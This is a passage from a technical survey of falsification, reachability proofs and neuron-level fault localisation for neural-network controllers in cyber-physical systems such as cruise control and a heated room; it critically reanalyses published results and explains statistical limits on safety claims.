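4. If the network fails too, report a counterexample. If it doesn't, the violation was a false alarm, and Synthify adjusts the formula to match the network better on that input before it continues.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with Ψ-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on eight systems whose networks earlier researchers had trained with DDPG. The systems are written in Python, not Simulink, so Shi and colleagues left out Breach, ForeSee and other tools made for Simulink. The search also appears to vary only the starting state, whereas a search on the cruise control benchmark has to find a 50-second signal.

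Shi and colleagues gave each tool 50 trials per system and repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify succeeded in every trial and Ψ-TaLiRo in 54.5% of them. In a second experiment, both tools searched for ten minutes. The last two columns of the table give the formula's average deviation from the network's commands, as a share of their range, and the number of false alarms in 50 trials.

| System | Ψ-TaLiRo, successful trials | Ψ-TaLiRo, violations in 10 min | Synthify, violations in 10 min | Deviation | False alarms |
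|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 99.8 | 561.1 | 31% | 1.6 |
| Pendulum | 0% | 0 | 23.9 | 14% | 4.4 |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 82.4 | 177.1 | 10% | 6.3 |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 59.9 | 150.9 | 7% | 3.5 |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 0 | 159.3 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Line of 4 cars | 42.0% | 5.7 | 626.6 | 11% | 0 |
| Line of 8 cars | 0% | 0 | 472.0 | 18% | 0 |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 90.1 | 470.7 | 40% | 0 |

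Shi and colleagues picked these eight from a set of 15, dropping the seven whose networks had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments. The selection makes sense for comparing search speed, but the 100% rate is not evidence of how Synthify would perform on a controller that rarely fails.

### Where the speed comes from

Shi and colleagues report that Synthify finds a single violation in 2.6 seconds on average, 12.8 times as fast as Ψ-TaLiRo, which takes 33.2. These averages cover the five systems on which both tools succeeded. The line of four cars accounts for most of the difference, since Synthify took 1.0 second on it and Ψ-TaLiRo took 129.2. Without that system, the averages are 3.0 and 9.2 seconds, so Synthify is about three times as fast.

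The gain also depends on how much of the running time the network uses. In the self-driving example, the network took 79% of Ψ-TaLiRo's time, so even a formula that took no time would make that search at most 4.7 times as fast. The possible gain is smaller on the Simulink benchmarks. The self-driving network has 125,000 weights between its hidden layers, whereas the two cruise-control networks in Lyu and colleagues' 2025 study have 300 and 450. If a network takes a fifth of the simulation time, removing it makes the search at most 1.25 times as fast.

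Synthify also succeeded more often in the same number of trials, which its speed doesn't explain. When Shi and colleagues removed the formula that imitates the network and searched with the network itself, the success rate fell from 100% to 51.7%. They don't say why violations should be easier to find with the formula. Robustness may change more evenly when a linear formula controls the plant, which would make simulated annealing less likely to get stuck. The formula may also be a worse controller than the network, so that the search soon reaches a region where violations occur, and the network may fail in much of that region too.

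Without the adjustment after false alarms, the success rate fell by 12.5 percentage points to 87.5%, and the share of the requirement's parts that the tool violated fell by the same amount. A complete failure on one of the eight systems would produce drops of this size, so the adjustment may have been essential on one system and unimportant on the rest.

Searching for a violation of one part of the requirement at a time also helped Synthify find violations of more parts. Across all systems, its violations covered 83.9% of the parts, compared with 35.3% for Ψ-TaLiRo. On the self-driving car, for example, Ψ-TaLiRo found runs in which the car turned too far to either side, but none in which it strayed too far from the centre line. Synthify chooses the part at random nine times out of ten, and otherwise takes the one with the lowest robustness so far. Shi and colleagues chose this ratio after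 a tuning experiment in which it covered 93.3% of the parts and a purely random choice covered 83.3%. But the same ratio covered only 83.9% in the main experiment, so the difference in the tuning experiment could be due to chance, and choosing at random every time might work just as well.

### False alarms and missed violations

Step 3 removes false alarms from the results, so they only add running time. Shi and colleagues take the small number of false alarms as evidence that the formula matches the network closely, but their figures contradict this. The oscillator has no false alarms despite having the worst match, with an average deviation of 40%, while the quadcopter has the most false alarms and one of the best matches.

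A more likely explanation is that the outcome on some systems hardly depends on the controller. If a run starts so close to the limit that almost any controller would exceed it, the formula and the network both fail, however different their commands are. Some of these tests may be impossible for any controller to pass. Synthify confirms that the original network fails, but doesn't check whether a better one would pass.

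Missed violations are a more serious problem, since step 3 can't detect them. Suppose a network controls the heated room exactly like Controller A up to 0.3 degrees above 20, but keeps its command constant at higher temperatures. A formula fitted to states below that point would be identical to Controller A. If the outdoor temperature never exceeds 1 °C, the formula keeps the excess below 0.4 degrees, so the search finds no violation and never runs the network to check one. But with the network in control, an outdoor temperature of 1 °C takes the excess past the limit of 0.5 at the seventh step. Synthify never corrects the formula's error above 20.3 degrees, because the search produces no false alarms.

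An engineer can reduce this risk by also running the original network on the inputs that came closest to a violation under the formula. In this example, that would expose the fault at once. Without this check, a search on the formula that finds no violation is weaker evidence of safety than an equally long search on the real system.

### Approximating the whole loop

After Synthify replaces the network, simulating the plant takes two thirds of its running time. Other tools therefore approximate the plant and the controller together. ARIsTEO, a competition tool, is meant for models that take hours to simulate once. In its 2026 set-up, it learned its first approximation from one run of the Simulink model. This approximation is a formula that predicts the next output from earlier inputs and outputs. Like Synthify, ARIsTEO uses false alarms to improve its approximation.

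FReaK and Sheikhi and Bak's coverage tool use a Koopman model, which describes a non-linear system with linear equations for a longer list of quantities. Take a system with two variables:

next x = 0.5x

next y = 0.8y + x²

The square makes the second equation non-linear. Adding z = x² as a third quantity makes all the equations linear: next x = 0.5x, next y = 0.8y + z and next z = 0.25z. Most real systems would need infinitely many extra quantities, so Sheikhi and Bak use a finite number of randomly chosen ones and fit the equations to recorded runs. Efficient algorithms can then optimise the input of the resulting linear system.

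These models of the whole loop are better supported than Synthify's formulas for neural controllers in Simulink, mainly because of FReaK's results on the steam condenser and the floating magnet in the 2025 competition. Nobody has published a comparable result for Synthify on a Simulink plant.

Mosaic also uses a model of the system. It uses the model to identify suspicious regions, which an optimiser then searches for violations. Its project page, *rq3 falsification*, compares it with Breach, random testing and a variant that explores at random before it optimises. The comparison covers 16 problems, including cruise-control and air-fuel networks, with 30 runs per method. Mosaic ranked first on 13 problems. It had the most successful runs on nine of these and tied for the most on the other four, where the number of simulations decided the ranking.

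The variant with random exploration is the best test of whether Mosaic's model helps. It beat the full method on two problems, one with a DDPG cruise control and one with an air-fuel network. According to the project page, Mosaic may have spent too much time looking for suspicious regions on these two problems. Breach did best on the remaining problem, but it had only one more successful run than Mosaic, which could easily be chance.

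### Newer work

FalsifAI, Synthify, Mosaic and the gradient method are not among the eight tools in the 2026 competition, so no common test shows which of them works best. Their published results also come from different networks, requirements and budgets.

CRLFal, one of two new tools in that competition, trains a network to choose the inputs and treats the system under test as a black box, whether or not it contains a neural controller. Its main innovation is to monitor each run while it is in progress and reward the network at each step according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. Ordinary robustness comes from the most critical moment of a run, so it does not show which other inputs contributed. Combining such a reward with information from inside the neural controller would be an obvious next step.

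Gaaloul (2025), in *CRII*, describes a research project at the University of Michigan-Dearborn on guided falsification for systems with neural components. Gaaloul lists the lack of benchmarks and the large number of possible inputs among the main obstacles. The project aims to reduce safety-critical failure rates by 20 to 30%, but has not yet demonstrated this reduction.

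## What can be concluded when no violation is found

Most falsification tools report nothing useful when a search ends without a counterexample. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, point out that engineers then cannot tell whether the system is safe, or even likely to be safe, and that this keeps falsification out of certification procedures. Part of the difficulty is that "safe" can stand for four different claims:

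| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample was found | a record of the search: input format, algorithm, budget | violations may lie where the search never went |
| Violations are rare | independent random runs from a stated distribution of inputs | real inputs may follow another distribution |
| No violation exists in the model | a proof covering every permitted starting state and signal | the model may differ from the machine |
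| The real system is safe | evidence about the model, evidence that the model matches the machine, and tests on the machine | conditions may arise that nobody considered |

Song and colleagues' searches failed to falsify 12 networks, which establishes only the claim in the top row for those networks. A proof doesn't automatically establish the weaker claims either. If a proof covers only five seconds of driving, violations may still be common over fifty seconds.

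### Random runs and the 3/n bound

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. All n runs then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which applies this formula to audits of AI research agents, gives an example in which 96 trials miss an event of probability 1% in 38% of cases. To get an upper bound on p, the tester finds the value at which n passes in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

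(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n independent random runs produce no failure, the failure probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The upper bound is therefore 3% after 100 runs without a failure and 1% after 300. A bound of one in a million requires three million runs, which take about a week at 0.2 seconds per run.

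The bound does not hold if the engineer uses the same runs to choose the controller. Suppose someone trains 20 networks, each of which fails in 1% of runs. Each network has a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs, so the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen network on 300 new runs.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. Suppose a cruise control fails only if the lead car brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² throughout the first ten seconds, and the tester draws the lead car's accelerations uniformly between −3 and 2 m/s². Such braking occurs in 1% of runs if each value lasts five seconds, but in one run in ten billion if each lasts one second, and neither figure measures how often drivers brake like that.

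### Why an optimiser's runs do not count

An optimiser uses earlier scores to choose the next input, so its runs are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. Once it settles in a local minimum, it may test nearly the same signal 200 times. If a search of 300 runs begins with 100 independent random samples, those 100 give a bound of 3%, and the other 200 don't lower it.

Runs aimed at failure may be stronger evidence than random ones if the score falls steadily towards the violations, but nobody can quantify this without knowing how the score behaves for inputs the search did not try. Song and colleagues ran up to 36,000 simulations on each controller. If these had been independent random runs with no violations, they would limit the failure probability to 0.008%. Because optimisers chose the inputs, the only usable bound comes from the 100 separate random tests, and it is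 3% for a network that passed them all.

Testers can favour dangerous inputs and still estimate the probability of failure if they know how much they favoured them. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) mentions this approach, called importance sampling. If the tester makes hard braking 50 times as common as in traffic, each failure under hard braking gets a weight of 1/50. An ordinary optimiser does not provide these weights.

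*STADS* (2018) applies an estimate from ecology to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. To estimate the chance that the next test shows a new kind of behaviour, the tester divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 6 kinds appeared once in 300 tests, the estimate is about 2%. When no test has exposed an error, *STADS* treats this estimate as an upper limit on the remaining risk. For a control loop, the tester would first have to define what counts as a kind of behaviour, for example a sequence of controller modes.

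Part-X, which one competition team used to find violations of the magnet's requirement, was built to give an answer when a search finds nothing. It works on boxes, each of which is a range of values for every control point:

1. Sample some inputs in each box and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness scores.
2. Estimate a cautious lower limit and upper limit for the robustness in the box.
3. If the lower limit is above zero, classify the box as safe. If the upper limit is below zero, classify it as violating.
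4. Cut every undecided box in two and sample again. Keep spending some simulations on classified boxes, and reopen any whose classification no longer holds.

The method estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement and maps where the violations occur. Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on three mathematical functions, with 5,000 evaluations each. The estimated shares were 41%, 8% and 18%, all within a percentage point of estimates from random sampling. A good controller fails on a far smaller share of inputs, so this was an easy test. For the second function, counting every undecided box as violating gave a more cautious estimate of 29% instead of 8%.

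The guarantee depends on how well the Gaussian process models the score inside each box, because the model can miss a narrow dip between samples. The share is a probability only if all inputs are equally likely, and it covers only signals that the chosen control points can produce.

### Proving a loop safe step by step

Reachability analysis replaces the single state of a simulation with a set of states. For a neural controller, it proceeds as follows:

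1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network could give for these states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach under these commands before the next command.
4. Check whether this set touches the unsafe states. If it doesn't, take the states at the end of the period and return to step 2.

If the sets contain no unsafe states throughout the chosen period, no run from the starting set can violate the requirement during that period. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools use larger sets with simpler shapes. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid, but it can make a safe system look unsafe. A tool whose set includes unsafe states must therefore return "unknown" unless it finds an actual violation.

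The heated room shows how the excess grows. Under Controller A, with 0 °C outside, the room keeps 0.9 of its d degrees above the target and the controller adds 0.1 − 0.4d. Suppose a tool computes these two ranges separately and adds them:

| Step | True range of d | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
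| 3 | 0.18 to 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.19 to 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.19 to 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.57 |

The true range halves at each step, but the computed range grows by 30% per step and exceeds the limit of 0.5 at the fifth. The upper end of the computed range combines a warm room with the command for a cool one, which can't happen. Halving the starting range delays the growth by less than three steps.

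Better tools preserve the link between state and command. If a tool can bound the controller's correction to within 0.01 of −0.4d, it can combine the two terms into 0.5d, and the width of the range settles at 0.04. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tool Sherlock did this for the cruise control, using a linear formula that matched the network's command to within 0.12.

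The wrapping effect is a second source of growth. If the true set is a tilted rectangle and the tool can store only upright boxes, the box includes corners that no run reaches, and the next step treats them as reachable. Tools counter this by using more flexible shapes or by splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes to prove that a network keeps a quadcopter at the right height. CORA, which uses sets with curved boundaries, took 33 seconds.

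### What the competition has proved for the cruise control

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for proofs about neural control systems. Sasaki and colleagues report that all four tools in the 2026 edition proved that the cruise-control network keeps the safe distance in the five-second braking scenario for every starting gap from 79 to 100 metres. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and gives a new command every 0.1 seconds.

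CORA took 3.18 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.92, JuliaReach 0.49 and immrax 0.12. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed 305 seconds on average with the tool NNV. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists 26.8 seconds for NNV, though on a different computer.

The proofs are complete for this scenario, but a car that never reacts to the lead car would pass it too. The falsification benchmark is far harder to prove because it lasts 50 seconds, which requires 500 rounds of the four steps instead of 50. The sets would also have to include every signal the lead car may follow, except those that make it reverse into the ego car.

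The fastest proof, from immrax, also applies to a slightly different loop, in which the network updates its command continuously, whereas the benchmark holds each command for 0.1 seconds. On a pendulum benchmark with a new command every 0.05 seconds, this difference reversed the result. The three other tools proved the requirement, but immrax found a violation.

GoTube, a statistical tool, gives weaker results than a proof but works on a wider range of problems. It encloses sampled runs in a tube that contains all possible runs with a chosen confidence, and it doesn't accumulate error from step to step. Manzanas Lopez (2024) reports that GoTube verified the cruise control at 90% confidence in 90 seconds, which is slower and weaker than the proofs. It did better on a cart that balances a pole, where the network gives a new command every 0.02 seconds. GoTube handled the full starting set in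 40 seconds, whereas CORA's proof in 2026 covered only a set with 40% of the original width in each dimension.

How a network is trained also affects whether a proof succeeds. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds with one trained on whole sets of states.

### Why most Simulink models stay out of reach

The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Many controllers in the falsification benchmarks are no larger, so the plant is often the greater obstacle to a proof. Proof tools need the plant's differential equations, which the competition supplies as short Matlab functions. *Finding Unknown Unknowns* notes that such tools do not apply to most large simulators, whether in Simulink or custom code. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues translated their Simulink plants with a program called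 HyST, but those plants had only two to six state variables.

Three common features of industrial models cause particular trouble:

- A look-up table uses a different formula in each cell. If the set of states crosses a cell boundary, the tool must enclose both formulas in a looser one or split the set. Splitting in two at each of ten steps produces 1,024 sets.
- A delay makes the next state depend on the past, so the tool has to track the past too. Storing a signal every 0.01 seconds for a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 20 state variables, more than any plant in the 2026 competition has in total.
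- A black-box block, such as compiled code from a supplier, can run but offers no equations. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also counts models that are too complex to reason about as black boxes.

Toyota's engine benchmark shows the consequence. Researchers proved properties of its polynomial version, while for the most complex version they obtained a statistical result.

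Whether over-approximation can prove a requirement also depends on the requirement's form. It can prove that something bad never happens, and it can also prove that an event happens by a deadline. JuliaReach, for example, proved that a simulated vehicle reaches its target by showing that the entire set of possible states lies inside the target after ten seconds. Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) are therefore too restrictive when they say, in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, that over-approximation works only for the first kind of requirement. If there is no deadline, no finite number of steps can rule out that the event happens later.

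Roop and colleagues make verification decidable by assuming that signals stay constant between samples. The assumption fails for a car closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s, because the gap shrinks by half a metre in 0.1 seconds.

### From the model to the machine

A proof about a model holds for a machine only if the model covers the machine's behaviour. The proof for Controller A guaranteed that the room stays within 0.5 degrees of its target as long as the outdoor temperature is at most 1.5 °C. If the real heater delivers 5% more heat than the model assumes, the room settles 0.68 degrees above its target when it is 1.5 °C outside. An engineer can repeat the proof for every heater strength from 100% to 105% of the modelled value, but the guarantee then holds only for outdoor temperatures up to 0.55 °C.

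Robustness scores show how much error a result can tolerate. If every margin in the real run stays within ε of its simulated value, the machine satisfies the requirement when the simulated robustness is above ε and violates it when the robustness is below −ε. The gradient search violated the steam condenser's limits by about 0.002, so the model would have to be extremely accurate for these violations to carry over to the real machine. Feedback also affects ε. With a constant error of 0.01 degrees per step, the total error reaches only 0.02 degrees under Controller A but grows without limit under Controller B.

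For a car, the braking model matters most. In one test, the ego car drives at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a lead car at 25 m/s, and both brake at 3 m/s². Without the lag, the gap stays long enough. If a wet road limits the ego car to 2.5 m/s², the gap becomes too short after 3.4 seconds, so a proof that assumes the car can brake at 3 m/s² doesn't apply on that road.

The engine benchmark assumes a perfect injector and perfect sensors. An uncorrected injector error of 5% hardly matters when the limit is 20%, but it is about seven times the competition's limit of 0.7%. Ice or dirt on the turbine's blades changes how much power they capture, so a controller that passed with clean blades may encounter different torques in use.

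Differences between the model and the real machine can also make a counterexample irrelevant, as with the instant jumps in wind speed in the turbine benchmark. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment* describes a search for the most likely counterexample rather than any counterexample, but this helps only if the engineer has a realistic model of how likely the inputs are.

A counterexample is easier than a proof to check on the physical system. An engineer can replay a dangerous braking signal on a test track with a soft dummy as the lead car, and one run may be enough to confirm the fault. No single run can confirm a proof, so the engineer has to compare the model with recorded runs across the whole range of speeds, loads and weather that the proof is meant to cover, and widen the model's parameter ranges wherever the two disagree.

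## Tracing a violation to neurons and weights

An engineer with a confirmed counterexample knows that the controller has to change, but not where. A cruise control that gets too close to the lead car after 30 seconds has already given 300 commands, all computed from the same few hundred weights. Fault localisation ranks the weights or neurons by how likely they are to be responsible for the violation.

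For image classifiers, such methods start from a single wrong answer, because each test image has a known label. A single acceleration command has no known correct value, so Lyu and colleagues check whether the whole run meets the requirement. If it doesn't, any command before the violation could be at fault, and only comparing many runs can narrow the search.

### Suspiciousness scores

The comparison comes from ordinary software testing, where programmers call it spectrum-based fault localisation. They run a set of tests and record which statements of the program each test executes. A statement that runs in most failing tests and few passing ones is suspicious. For a network, weights or neurons take the place of statements, and "relevant to the commands" takes the place of "executed". Each weight gets four counts:

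- ef: failing tests in which it was relevant
- nf: failing tests in which it was not
- ep: passing tests in which it was relevant
- np: passing tests in which it was not

A formula such as the Ochiai measure, ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep)), turns the counts into a score. Suppose 10 of 100 tests fail. Weight A is relevant in 8 of the failing tests and 3 of the 90 passing ones, so it scores 8 / √(10 × 11) = 0.76. Weight B is relevant in all 10 failing tests but also in 80 passing ones, so it scores 10 / √(10 × 90) = 0.33. B's relevance in every failing test is weak evidence because B is relevant in 90 of the 100 tests overall.

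| Measure | Formula | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep)) | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Tarantula | x / (x + y), with x = ef / (ef + nf) and y = ep / (ep + np) | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Jaccard | ef / (ef + nf + ep) | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Kulczynski2 | average of ef / (ef + nf) and ef / (ef + ep) | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| D*, with exponent 3 | ef³ / (ep + nf) | 102.4 | 12.5 |
| Op2 | ef − ep / (ep + np + 1) | 7.97 | 9.12 |

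Only the order within a row matters. Op2 puts B first because the term for passing tests is always below 1 and so can't outweigh one additional failing test. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), which applies these measures to the decisions of reinforcement-learning agents, recommends using several because none is best for every kind of program.

### When a weight counts as relevant

Nearly every weight has some effect on every command, unlike a program statement, which either runs or doesn't. Lyu and colleagues' method for weights, SpectAcle, therefore calculates each weight's forward impact by multiplying the weight's share of its neuron's input by the slope of the command with respect to that neuron's output.

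Suppose a neuron has two inputs. One has the value 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. The other has the value 1 and a weight of −3, so it contributes −3. Ignoring signs, their shares are 2/5 and 3/5. If the command rises by 0.2 for each unit of the neuron's output, the forward impacts are 0.08 and 0.12.

The whole procedure is:

1. Run the tests and record every neuron's output at every time step.
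2. Cut each failing run at the moment the violation begins, because later commands can't have caused it.
3. At each remaining step, mark the k weights with the largest forward impact in each hidden layer as relevant.
4. Add the steps to the four counts. Scale up the steps from failing runs, so that a run cut short counts as much as a full one.
5. Compute the scores and list the most suspicious weights.

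Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two weights, one passing run of four steps and one failing run cut off after three. With k = 1, the first weight is relevant in three passing steps and no failing ones. The second is relevant in one passing step and all three failing ones, and scaling raises that failing count to four. The second weight's Jaccard score is therefore 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8, while the first weight scores 0.

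A second version of SpectAcle gives more weight to commands shortly before the violation. If the violation begins at time τ, a step at time t has weight 0.54 − 0.46 cos(πt/τ). For a violation at 20 seconds, a command at 5 seconds has weight 0.21, one at 10 seconds 0.54 and one at 20 seconds 1. This weighting is reasonable when the harmful command comes late. If a cruise control instead drives too close to a slower car and then correctly brakes as hard as it can, the formula gives the most weight to the braking rather than to the earlier commands that brought the car too close.

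### Results on 6,067 faulty controllers

Measuring how often the ranking is right requires knowing which weights are faulty, so Lyu and colleagues introduced the faults themselves. They started with nine neural control systems for four plants (the cruise control, the air-fuel control, the steam condenser and the water tank). Pairing the systems with their requirements gave 13 correct benchmarks, each of which passed 100 random tests. They then changed one weight at a time to a random value from a range somewhat wider than that of the network's own weights. They kept a change if the altered controller passed between 10 and 90 of the tests, and combined such changes into controllers with up to five faults.

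The main result is the share of changed weights on the list of suspects, averaged over all list lengths up to a fifth of the network. Picking weights at random gives 0.10. The table shows plain averages over each plant's benchmarks, with k set to a fifth of the weights that had any impact and Kulczynski2 as the measure. The simpler "any impact" rule counts every weight with a forward impact above zero as relevant.

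| Plant | Time-weighted SpectAcle (range) | Unweighted SpectAcle | Any impact, time-weighted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Air-fuel control | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.37) | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Steam condenser | 0.52 (0.35 to 0.61) | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Water tank | 0.27 (0.23 to 0.31) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The ranking is clearly informative, but it is less precise than one would expect from the claim in the paper's summary that SpectAcle can detect most of the faults. If faults are found most often at the top of the list, as they should be, the share found with the longest list is at most twice the average, or about 42% for the cruise control. The condenser's high figures come from only 314 of the 6,067 faulty controllers, and one of its three networks has just 18 weights.

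SpectAcle's advantage over the simpler rule also disappears on the larger cruise-control network. For the requirement about recovering a safe gap, the simpler rule scored 0.27 and time-weighted SpectAcle scored 0.15. Lyu and colleagues pool all the benchmarks in their statistical tests, which hides this reversal.

Most of the weights on any list are not faulty. On the same network, with the requirement about gap and speed, an average of 96.8% of the listed weights were not faulty, compared with 97.2% for a random list. Even a perfect ranking would have given 86%, because a list of up to 90 weights contains at most five faults. A repair program can use such a list to decide where to search, but a person learns little from it about what went wrong.

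Time-weighting beat equal weighting in 63% of the settings and lost in 32%, but their averages in the table barely differ. Kulczynski2 was the best measure, followed by Ochiai, Jaccard and D*, with Tarantula last.

### From weights to neurons

Tactical, which Lyu and colleagues published the same year, ranks neurons. It uses the eight activation patterns that they adapted from FalsifAI, such as an output that stays above a threshold or rises quickly. A neuron is relevant in a run if it shows the chosen pattern at least once before the violation begins. Each run adds 1 to one of the neuron's four counts, however often the pattern occurs.

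Lyu and colleagues used the same four plants and created 3,504 faulty controllers from 12 correct benchmarks, each with up to three changed weights. They chose the thresholds and durations on 716 of these controllers and tested on the other 2,788, which guards against settings that only fit the test data. The table shows their average results for neurons in each plant, on the same scale as before.

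| Pattern | Cruise control | Air-fuel control | Water tank | Steam condenser | All 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive differential | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Instant | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Monotonic increase | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Timed | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Instant top-k | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Negative differential | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
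| Timed top-k | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Monotonic decrease | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A rise in output worked best, and every pattern beat random choice on average. Lyu and colleagues explain that a neuron loses influence on the command as its output falls. The patterns that involve time add little, since the instant pattern, which ignores duration and change, comes within 0.01 of the best. The instant pattern also did best with the lowest of the three thresholds they tried, which was at the bottom of the observed range of outputs, so a neuron only had to be slightly active once to qualify.

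On the larger condenser network, three of the patterns gave exactly 0.0997, which is no better than chance. All the neurons probably showed these patterns in every run, so their scores tied. Suites of 100 tests gave significantly better rankings than suites of 20, but the effect was small.

The ranking of the measures was almost reversed for neurons. Tarantula, the worst measure for weights, was the best for neurons, and Kulczynski2 fell to fifth out of seven. Lyu and colleagues say Tarantula failed on weights because it gives too little importance to failing tests, and succeeded on neurons because it emphasizes passing tests. They gave both explanations after seeing the results, and neither could have been used to predict the other outcome. An engineer with a new controller therefore can't know in advance which measure to trust.

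### What injected faults leave out

In both studies, a "faulty" weight is one that the experimenters changed. This provides a known answer to check against, but makes the task easier than real debugging.

The selection of faults favours weights that are easier to find. SpectAcle's benchmarks contain about 5,000 weights, counting each network once per requirement. Trying up to 20 random values for each weight produced only 574 suitable single faults. For the other weights, the changes mostly did too little or too much damage. A weight that can spoil at least 10% of the tests by itself probably has a large influence on the command, and SpectAcle is designed to find weights with a large forward impact. Ranking the weights by absolute size would have been a useful baseline, since it needs no tests.

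A neuron can also cause a fault by staying inactive. If it should have switched on to make the car brake but stayed off, its output is zero. The weights that carry this output to the next layer therefore have no forward impact at that moment, and the analysis doesn't flag them as suspect. Lyu and colleagues identify this gap as future work.

Real failures may be much rarer than injected ones. A cruise-control network in *AutoRepair* violated its requirement in 318 of 10,000 random runs, or about three in every 100. If a test set has only one failing run and each run counts once, every weight relevant in that run has an Ochiai score of 1 / √(1 + ep), where ep is the number of passing runs in which the weight is also relevant. The weight relevant in the fewest passing runs then ranks first, whether or not it is at fault. An engineer can create more failing runs by varying the counterexample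 slightly, but near-copies of one run add little information.

The most serious objection is that a badly trained network may not have a small set of faulty weights. Suppose part of a controller multiplies its input by w = 2 and then by v = 4, giving 8 times the input when the correct result is 6 times. Changing w to 1.5 corrects it, and so does changing v to 3. If an experimenter had created the fault by raising v from 3 to 4, only v would count as the right answer. After ordinary training there is no such known change, so either weight could equally be called the fault.

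Other faults are not in the weights. For example, MathWorks' DDPG cruise control lacks an input for the gap to the car ahead. A network trained only on gentle traffic may have every weight well fitted to the wrong data. In both cases, a suspiciousness ranking would still put some weight at the top.

In the Tactical study, Lyu and colleagues included six controllers that were faulty after training. Nobody knows which neurons cause these faults, so they could test the ranking on these controllers only by repairing the neurons it listed.

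### Correlation with failure

A suspiciousness score measures correlation. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) compare diagnosis based on correlation to blaming a student's green jacket for failed exams because the student always wore it.

A controller has many weights that are associated with failures but don't cause them. Suppose one weight is correct and matters only when the car brakes hard. Dangerous situations call for hard braking, so the weight is relevant in all 10 failing tests but in only 5 of the 90 passing ones. Its Ochiai score is 10 / √(10 × 15) = 0.82, which ranks it above Weight A with 0.76. If A is the real fault, a repair that starts at the top of the list will change the correct braking weight first.

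Violations that no controller could avoid make this worse. In one such test, the ego car starts 55 metres behind a slower car that brakes fully. These tests count as failures even though the network may have acted correctly, and they raise the suspicion scores of the weights that made it brake. SpectAcle's experiments avoid this problem because the original controller passed every test, which shows that all of them were feasible. Falsification can produce tests that no controller could pass, and an engineer should remove these before computing any scores.

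Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not establish a cause. They cite three conditions from the theory of actual causality: the cause comes before the effect, the effect would not have happened without it, and no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions. Cutting the run at the violation satisfies the first condition. Checking the second would require overriding the controller's command and rerunning the simulation, which they leave to future work.

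Another way to check a weight is to change it and rerun the tests, which is practical for small networks. On the larger cruise-control network, 100 tests took about 331 seconds, so trying one new value for each of the 450 weights would take 41 hours. SpectAcle takes 11 minutes on the same network, including the tests. A sensible compromise would be to rank the weights, then try changing only those at the top. Trying one value per weight may still miss the right correction, and changing weights one at a time can't expose faults that depend on several weights together.

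*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the number of trials by treating each layer as a unit. It measures how changes to each layer's weights affect the error of the whole control loop and then, while the system runs, adapts only the layer with the largest effect.

Measuring the effect of a neuron or weight requires the closed loop. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra about 253 parameters of a network that steers a tractor. The model gave no answer for 252 of them, on the grounds that one weight's effect in the closed loop can't be judged locally. In another test, asked how each parameter affects stability, it abstained on only five, which have no effect when the tractor drives almost straight.

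### Finding a cause in the controller's behaviour

Lu and colleagues avoid the weights altogether and look for the commands that caused a violation. They treat the controller as a table that gives a command for every small range of inputs, and then proceed as follows:

1. Replace the whole table with random commands and simulate the run. Repeat until a table satisfies the requirement.
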